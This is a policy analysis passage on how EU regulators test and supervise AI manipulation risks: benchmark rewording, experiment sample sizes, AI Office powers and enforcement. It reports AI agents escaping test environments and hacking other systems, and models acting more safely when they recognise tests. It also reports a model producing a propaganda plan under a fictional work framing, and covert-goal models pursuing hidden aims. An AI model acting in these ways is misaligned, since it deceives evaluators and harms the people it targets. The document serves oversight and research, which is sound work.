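Outsiders gained a tool for checking providers' statements in September 2026. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) combines 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks, sorts them under the Code's four main risks and reports how 18 models scored on them. Anyone can see which benchmarks a score is based on, rerun the tests or add new ones. Higher scores mean safer behaviour.

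The method's main addition is to make the same request in several ways, by rewording it, changing its tone, presenting it differently or asking the model to reconsider its answer. It also places the request in a realistic work setting, with invented documents and a job for the model to do. In one example, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused a direct request for propaganda to undermine feminist movements, but outlined a plan when the request came from a fictional consulting firm with supporting documents.

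Emmerson and colleagues then report both an average score and a worst-case score, which counts only the model's least safe answer to each item. For example, if refusals score 100 and acceptances score 0, a model that refuses four versions of a harmful request and accepts the fifth has an average of 80 and a worst-case score of 0. The 18 models' worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower than their average scores.

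The worst-case result is more relevant to deliberate misuse, because a dishonest customer can keep rewording a request until it works. But this result tends to get worse as testers try more versions. A legal threshold based on it would have to specify how many versions to try, or providers would look worse for testing more thoroughly.

In the published overview, seven of the nine companies scored lower on manipulation than on any of the other three risks. The manipulation items may be harder to pass, so the lower scores do not necessarily mean that the companies' models are more dangerous in this respect. A person also compared the reworded items with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of the manipulation items did. Changing a few words can turn a manipulative request into ordinary advocacy. The 67% figure is uncertain because the check covered only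 24 reworded manipulation items.

Users can also choose how much a model's general ability should lower its score:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Here *s* is the safety score, *c* is a measure of general capability and *w* is the weight the user gives to capability. A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability of 60 scores 80 if the weight is zero and about 57 if it is 0.5. The reasoning is that the same bad tendency is more dangerous in a more capable model. But the capability measure is a general intelligence index, which is only a rough guide to persuasiveness.

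Emmerson and colleagues state that their index is not a complete measure of systemic risk or legal compliance. A regulator can use it to find specific questions to ask providers. For example, if a provider reports that its model refuses to write propaganda, but the open tests show that the model complies when the request looks like office work, the AI Office can ask the provider to explain the difference. The index cannot show whether the propaganda would convince anyone, because no people took part in its tests of the models.

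### How many people an experiment needs

To find out whether people would be convinced, a provider has to recruit participants, and the number it needs grows quickly as the effect gets smaller. Suppose it wants to know whether its new model is more persuasive than its old one. Half of the participants talk to each model, and everyone rates their opinion afterwards. The approximate number of people needed in each group is:

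n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d² ≈ 15.7 × SD² / d²

The letter *d* is the smallest difference the provider wants to detect, in points on the 100-point scale. SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's ratings vary. The 1.96 limits to 5% the chance of reporting a difference, in either direction, when none exists. The 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*. The 2 accounts for the effect of chance on both groups' averages.

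If we assume a standard deviation of 25, a test needs about 390 people per group to detect a 5-point difference (15.7 × 625 / 25). It needs about 9,800 per group to detect a 1-point difference, because detecting a difference one fifth as large takes 25 times as many people.

| Difference to detect | People per group | Both groups | Three subjects in three countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 390 | 790 | 7,100 |
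| 3 points | 1,090 | 2,200 | 20,000 |
| 1 point | 9,800 | 20,000 | 177,000 |

Google DeepMind had about 1,020 to 1,220 people in each group for each subject. On the same assumption, that is enough to reliably detect a difference of around 3 points with the three countries combined, or about 5 or 6 points within a single country.

These numbers limit what a provider can find out in the 20 business days the Code gives as an example. If a recruitment company could supply 1,000 suitable people per working day, the provider could recruit enough participants for a 5-point comparison in one day. A 1-point comparison would take all 20 days, leaving no time to translate the materials, obtain ethical approval or analyse the results. Repeating the 1-point comparison for three topics in each of three countries would take more than eight months, and the provider might have released another model by then.

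Developers often adjust a model until shortly before release, which leaves little time to test the final version. They could run a large experiment on an early version and a smaller one on the final version to check for important changes. Detecting a difference of 3.5 points, like the one between the two versions of GPT-4o, takes about 800 people per group, which a developer could manage in the final weeks.

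A provider can reduce the number of participants it needs by adjusting for people's first ratings. If those ratings explain half of the variation in final ratings, it needs only about half as many participants. It should also test both models in the same experiment. If it instead compares this year's result with last year's, each measured against its own control group, chance affects four averages rather than two. It then needs twice as many people in each of twice as many groups, or four times as many participants in total.

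Even so, no practical experiment can detect very small changes. A provider would need about 109,000 people per group to detect the 0.3-point increases that the Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models could allow. Comparing every new model with the same earlier model would make the accumulated increase easier to detect.

A small experiment can also help a provider that would rather not find a problem. With 50 people per group, it would probably miss a 5-point increase, and the provider could then report "no significant difference", which means only that the experiment did not detect one. In Google DeepMind's policy experiments, the effect of the covert-goal model on donations was not significant, but the data were consistent with odds of donating up to 58% higher than among people who read cards.

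A regulator could deal with this by asking the provider to show that any increase is smaller than, say, 2 points, even at the upper end of the range of uncertainty, rather than asking whether the experiment found an increase. A provider with too few participants would then fail the test and have a reason to recruit more.

### What separates a test result from real harm

Research ethics limit what even the largest experiment can measure. Akbulut and colleagues considered it indefensible to cause participants real harm, so participants in the UK finance experiments could lose at most half of a £1 bonus, whereas the average user of the savings chatbot lost €2,000. The real effect could be smaller than the measured one if people think harder when their savings are at stake, or larger if fear of losing money makes them easier to pressure.

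The same limit applies to the choice of participants. A tester cannot ethically recruit recently widowed people to see whether a chatbot can talk them into a bad investment, even though they may be among the people most at risk. Google DeepMind is exploring ethical ways to test more sensitive situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. King warns that the company's laboratory results do not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

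Another gap is between individual and social effects, since small changes in individuals can add up. Suppose a chatbot's hidden preference raises the share of people who switch sides on a referendum question from 35.0% to 35.5%. If 40 million people discuss the question with the chatbot, 200,000 more of them switch. A provider would need about 143,000 people in each test group to detect that increase.

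Such effects do not always add up. If rival chatbots push people in opposite directions, much of the change may cancel out, and friends or journalists may correct some of it. The danger is greatest when many products use the same biased model, since they all push people in the same direction. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments, which examine one person talking to one model, only partly address manipulation of groups or whole societies.

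A model may also recognise that it is being tested, for instance from a famous question or an artificial situation, and answer more carefully than it would with a customer. Emmerson and colleagues created realistic work settings to try to avoid this. Across all four risks, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 85.0 on reworded questions and 90.7 in work settings, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 69.0 to 51.5. The reworded questions alone would have made DeepSeek's model look much safer than it was in the work settings. However, the scores cannot show whether the models recognised the simpler questions as tests or just responded to the additional context.

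Experiments on people reduce this problem, because real users give unpredictable answers. But an instruction to use particular manipulative techniques is unusual, and a model could treat it as a sign that it is being tested. This is another reason to include a group like Google DeepMind's covert-goal group, whose instructions resemble those an ordinary company might write.

### The signatories' scenarios of March 2026

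Which of these tests a provider needs depends partly on how people would encounter the manipulation. On 27 March 2026 the Commission's taskforce for signatories of the Code discussed how to define realistic scenarios. According to CADE, participants considered manipulation through chatbots, applications and widely distributed AI-generated content. Research organisations presented methods for evaluating the risks, and the taskforce planned to refine the scenarios.

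A user might talk directly to a general-purpose chatbot about a referendum every evening for two months while it gradually steers her towards one side. Google DeepMind's design fits the individual conversations well, but a provider would have to extend it over many sessions to test for gradual change.

In an application scenario, people use another company's product, as the savings chatbot's customers did. The covert-goal group is the closest match, because the business supplies the hidden aim and the model decides how to pursue it. No provider can test every application. Since results in one subject did not predict results in another, a provider that tested only shopping advice could not safely assume the findings also apply to health or savings. It could instead test the fields where people have the most to lose.

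AI-generated content may manipulate people who never interact with the model. For example, a campaign could use a model to write thousands of posts to voters under false names. Google DeepMind's experiments do not cover this use. A provider could first test whether the model will write such posts, then show a sample to participants and measure their reactions. The provider would still have to estimate how many people would see the posts in a real campaign, which depends more on social networks and the campaign's budget than on the model.

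## Supervision by the AI Office since August 2026

A provider's tests for manipulation mean little legally unless someone can question them. Providers of new general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. By 6 December, it had publicly used only its power to request information, and no public request or proceeding specifically concerned manipulation.

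### The powers that took effect on 2 August

The AI Office exercises these powers on behalf of the European Commission. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists the article that grants each power, and the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor describes what the powers allow.

| Article | Power | Possible use against a weak manipulation assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Obtain the full results of a persuasion experiment |
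| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to it | Repeat the experiment independently |
| 93 | Require corrective measures, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Add safeguards, or take the model off the market |
| 101 | Fine the provider | Penalise a missing or inadequate assessment |

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The maximum is 6% under the Digital Services Act and 7% for breaking the AI Act's ban on manipulation.

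The AI Office also enforces that ban, but only against some products. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office is responsible when the same company provides both the AI system and the underlying model, and when a system is part of a very large platform or search engine. National authorities handle most other systems. If a small firm built the savings chatbot on another company's model, a national authority would enforce the ban against the firm, while the AI Office would supervise the model's developer. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact.

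The AI Office has opened three channels for tips. Anyone can complain about an AI system it supervises, companies that build on a model can report the model's provider, and people who work with providers can report violations securely. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter asked for a whistleblower channel in 2025. Such a channel could help the Office detect manipulation risks, because an employee may know that a company repeated a persuasion test until the result fell below its risk tier.

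### From a first question to a fine

Suppose the invented provider with a tier of 10 points added the 20% allowance for later improvements to its estimate of 8.0, got 9.6 and released the model. An official who thought the allowance was too small could proceed roughly as follows.

1. Talk to the provider. The AI Office calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first tool, according to WSGR Data Advisor. The official asks why the provider chose 20% and not 40%.
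2. Send a formal request. The AI Office asks for the participants' ratings, the instructions given to the model and any earlier experiments. If the provider doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to respond, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains. Inaccurate answers can also lead to a fine.
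3. Test the model. The AI Office or independent experts run their own experiment with better instructions. Suppose their cautious estimate is 9.0 points. Even with the provider's own 20% allowance, the result is 10.8, which is above the tier.
4. Seek changes. The provider could offer to add safeguards, and the Commission could make that commitment binding, as it did with TikTok Lite under the Digital Services Act. Otherwise the Commission could request specific measures or restrict the model.
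5. Open proceedings. The Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can see the documents behind the findings.
6. Decide. The Commission closes the case or imposes a fine, which the provider can challenge in the EU courts.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the rules for the last two steps. The Commission does not have to follow the six steps in order, and it can request information or test a model before it opens proceedings. In urgent cases, it can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. This power suits sudden dangers better than gradual changes in opinion, so its clearest use against manipulation would probably be shortly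 before an election.

The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each formal step restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court. Long deadlines help in manipulation cases because the evidence may take years to appear.

In the invented case, the provider would dispute the third step. It could argue that the AI Office used a different control group or unrealistic instructions. Because the provider set the tier itself, a result of 10.8 would show only that the model had exceeded the company's own threshold, and the Commission would still have to prove a breach of Article 55. It would be much easier to prove a signatory's procedural failures, such as having no measurable tier for manipulation or not looking for outside evaluators.

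### Access to the model

The AI Office needs access to the model to run its own experiment. The AI Act mentions access through APIs, the interfaces that connect software to a model, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission published draft rules in March 2026 to define this access more precisely. It adopted the final rules on 20 July, and they entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

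Under the final rules, the Commission can request a model's weights, access to the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state during a conversation. It can request every level of access the provider's employees have. It can also set minimum speeds, which matter if a thousand participants need to chat with the model on the same day.

Ordinary API access would be enough to repeat an experiment like Google DeepMind's. With the weights, evaluators could also remove the model's refusals and measure how persuasive it is without them. The Commission can require the provider to switch off any logging that would track the evaluation, so the provider couldn't study the test conversations and adjust the model to do better. The list of what evaluators may access covers the model and the systems around it but does not mention users' conversations, so the AI Office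 would probably have to seek evidence from those through an information request.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, supported most of the draft. Its response, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), also made seven recommendations, few of which appear in the final rules.

| Recommendation | Final rules |
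|---|---|
| Stricter independence rules for experts, including a 12-month ban on joining a provider afterwards | Experts must declare their interests, but there is no such ban |
| Interim measures that clearly cover models already on the market and remain available during proceedings | Still tied to the period before proceedings, with no explicit mention of models already on the market |
| Confidentiality for companies that complain about a provider | No specific rule |
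| Grounds and limits for repeated penalty payments | Mentioned only in the rules on time limits |
| Published summaries of evaluations, and a way for outsiders to submit evidence | Neither |
| Longer evaluations for riskier models | No minimum length |
| Access to versions with and without safeguards | Not mentioned, but employee-level access could include both |

The last recommendation is especially relevant to manipulation. In Google DeepMind's health experiments, the model's safeguards may have hidden part of its persuasive ability, and an evaluation of only the released version would have had the same problem. The Commission can probably get access to a version without those safeguards under the wording on employees, but a provider could dispute this.

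The lack of published summaries matters because signatories publish little about their assessments. If the AI Office tested a popular model and found it highly manipulative, the rules would not require the Office to tell the public. The Office would have good reasons to withhold some details, such as the instructions that made the model most manipulative, but a summary could leave those out.

When the Commission appoints an expert, it assesses independence by considering the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked in the pharmaceutical industry within the past three years. Because there are too few qualified evaluators, Uuk proposed admitting people straight from AI companies until August 2028 and tightening the rules after that. This is a reasonable compromise for evaluating manipulation, which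 also requires knowing how to run experiments on people.

### The requests so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. These duties include assessing systemic risks, so some questions may have concerned manipulation, but the Commission's public description of the requests does not mention manipulation.

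Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the requests concerned how companies protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. She did not name the recipients. Some providers received no request because they had already been in close contact with the Commission. The AI Office separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

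Later requests concerned security incidents during the summer in which AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. In October, Euronews reported that the AI Office was questioning both companies (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's account of that report, the Office had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient (*EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). In November, the Commission asked for more details, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

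The Commission could open formal investigations in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers.

These cases are about hacking, but they could settle whether the AI Act applies to models that are still being tested, which also matters for manipulation. The Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that the Act covers such models. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission succeeds with that argument, the AI Office might also be able to question how a company handles an unusually persuasive model before releasing it.

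The AI Office understandably began with hacking, because a company whose systems have been attacked can describe what happened and when, while someone who has gradually changed her mind about a tax may have nothing to report. The Commission has at least explicitly threatened strong measures. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

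### Staff and expertise

In their July 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute page, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended 100 staff for the Commission's AI safety unit and 200 for implementing the AI Act overall. They praised the existing staff but thought there were too few, and said constant urgent deadlines left nobody free to follow developments at the frontier of AI. They cited the UK's AI Security Institute as a model because it pays technical experts unusually well for a government body and approaches them directly.

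The Commission gave no staff number to compare with these targets in its August 2026 announcement. It mentioned a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. Both can help the AI Office judge an experiment, but the Office still needs full-time officials who can read every provider's reports and follow up on them.

According to Uuk's newsletter, several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers argued in an open letter in November 2026 that the EU needs to be able to verify what providers declare about themselves, because the most demanding duties depend on those declarations. They also wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

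### The €1.2 million for harmful manipulation

The AI Office is paying contractors to fill some of the gaps. In 2025 it announced a tender worth €9.08 million, divided into six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) lists the amounts.

| Lot | Budget |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | €2.00 million |
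| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.80 million |
| Loss of control | €1.80 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.20 million |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.20 million |
| Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million |

Manipulation receives the least money of the Code's four main risks. Yet according to Vanschoren, the tests for it are less mature than those for cybersecurity, so it probably needs more new work.

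The contractor for each risk organises workshops with the AI Office, develops tests, writes a standard procedure and reporting template for risk assessments, and monitors the risk. In the chemical and biological lot, the workshops are meant to produce scenarios and thresholds, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. If the manipulation contractor does the same, the AI Office will have its own threshold to compare with the ones providers set for themselves.

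The contract for chemical and biological risks runs for three years. If the manipulation contract does too, its budget would be €400,000 a year. Detecting a 1-point difference between two models in a persuasion experiment takes about 20,000 participants, or €100,000 at an assumed €5 each. Repeating the comparison for three subjects in three countries takes about 177,000 participants, or €885,000. That is almost three quarters of the lot's total budget, excluding researchers' pay. The AI Office can therefore afford to check a few doubtful results, but not to repeat every provider's tests.

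FAR.AI leads the group that won the chemical and biological lot. SecureBio (2026), a partner in the group, announced its role in February. The consultancy Technopolis Group has announced that it will work on sociotechnical risks. It is not clear who won the manipulation lot or what the winner has delivered.

### What real conversations could add

The AI Office could use fewer resources to learn about manipulation by studying models already in use. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the Office presented this approach to the Code's signatories on 17 July 2026. In its August requests, the Office asked how companies monitor use, so the subject has already moved from discussion to formal supervision.

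Real conversations can reveal things about manipulation that experiments cannot. Real users may have their pensions at stake, talk to the same chatbot for months, or be too vulnerable for an ethical tester to recruit. After release, providers can also see what their customers tell the model to do, which they could only guess beforehand.

Conversation logs have no control group, however. A provider could partly solve this by first giving a new model to a randomly chosen half of its users. If 5.0% of people who discuss investments with the old model click through to buy a fund, the provider would need about 750,000 such people in each group to detect a rise to 5.1% with the new one. Recruiting that many for a paid experiment would be impractical, but a very popular chatbot might have that many users discussing investments within weeks.

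Even then, the provider can learn little from a click about why someone made a decision, and it may never learn whether the user lost money. Testing the new model on hundreds of thousands of people is also an ethical problem if the provider already suspects that the model is manipulative. Data from real use are therefore best for catching what earlier tests missed, and they don't justify releasing a model without testing it first.

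The July meeting also covered "marginal-risk" clauses, which allow a provider to relax its approach when a competitor releases a potentially unsafe model. OpenAI's 2025 framework has one. CADE reports that the AI Office stressed that providers should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. That makes it harder for a company to defend a manipulative chatbot by pointing to a rival's, though the meeting summary does not define "exceptional".

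### ChatGPT under both Acts

ChatGPT is subject to the Digital Services Act as a very large search engine, and the models behind it are subject to the AI Act. Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to prevent duplication. When a model is part of a very large platform or search engine, the Digital Services Act's rules on risk apply to it, and authorities should presume that the provider has met the corresponding duties in the AI Act. The presumption does not hold if significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover.

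OpenAI could use this recital to argue that a good assessment of ChatGPT is enough, but the argument is weak for manipulation. OpenAI also sells access to its models to other companies, and an assessment of ChatGPT would not cover a savings chatbot built by one of them. It is also unclear whether the Digital Services Act requires OpenAI to assess ordinary chat or only search, and the presumption can hardly extend to a function that nobody has assessed. In any case, OpenAI committed to assessing harmful manipulation when it signed the Code.

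The two assessments would examine different things:

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| What the company assesses | ChatGPT as people in the EU use it | The model, wherever companies may use it |
| What it could reveal about manipulation | Effects of sources, advertisements and design | How persuasive the model can be when someone misuses it |
| When | Every year, and before critical new functions | Before release, with updates |
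| Who checks | A paid auditor, the Commission and vetted researchers | Outside evaluators and the AI Office |
| What the public sees | The assessment and audit report, with cuts | A summary, if necessary |

Suppose ChatGPT recommends a fund whose manager also advertises on the service. A test of the model alone would probably miss a connection between the advertisement and the recommendation, but an assessment of the service should look for one. OpenAI could also find nothing wrong with ChatGPT while a dishonest customer of OpenAI used the same model to invent deadlines. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the two assessments overlap, because the assessment of ChatGPT must also consider the model's design where it affects search answers.

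Some duplication is inevitable, but it need not add much work. OpenAI could run one large persuasion experiment on ChatGPT and use the results in both reports, as long as it also tested the model for the AI Office without ChatGPT's safeguards. Since the Commission supervises both sets of duties, it could ask for the results in a common format.

Gaps may be a bigger problem. If OpenAI gave ChatGPT a much longer memory without changing the model, the chatbot could draw on what a user had confided over a year when it argued with her. The model team might regard this as a product change, while the product team might not consider it a new function with a "critical impact". Under the Code, OpenAI should consider the reasonably foreseeable ways its model will work with other software, so the AI Office could ask about memory even if the annual assessment of ChatGPT left it out.
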